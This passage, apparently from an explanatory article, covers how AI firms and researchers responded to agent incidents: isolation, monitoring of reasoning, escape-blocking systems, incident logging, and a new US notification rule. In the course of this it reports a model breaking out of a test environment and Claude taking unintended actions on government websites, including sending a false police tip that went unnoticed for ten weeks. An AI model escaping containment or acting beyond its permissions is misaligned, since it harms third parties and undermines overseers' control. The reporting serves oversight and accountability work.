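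The break-in was too serious to ignore. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and promised tighter limits on internet access, better isolation and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. By October, Anthropic had also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

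The companies set these measures themselves and could weaken them under commercial pressure. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping activity logs and records of agents' reasoning for investigators, who would need the companies' cooperation to get them. Aviation investigators have had access to comparable records for decades.

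The US government now requires AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. It is too early to tell whether the requirement will last or how officials will enforce it. It also can help only after a company notices an incident, and Anthropic did not find the false police tip until ten weeks after Claude sent it.
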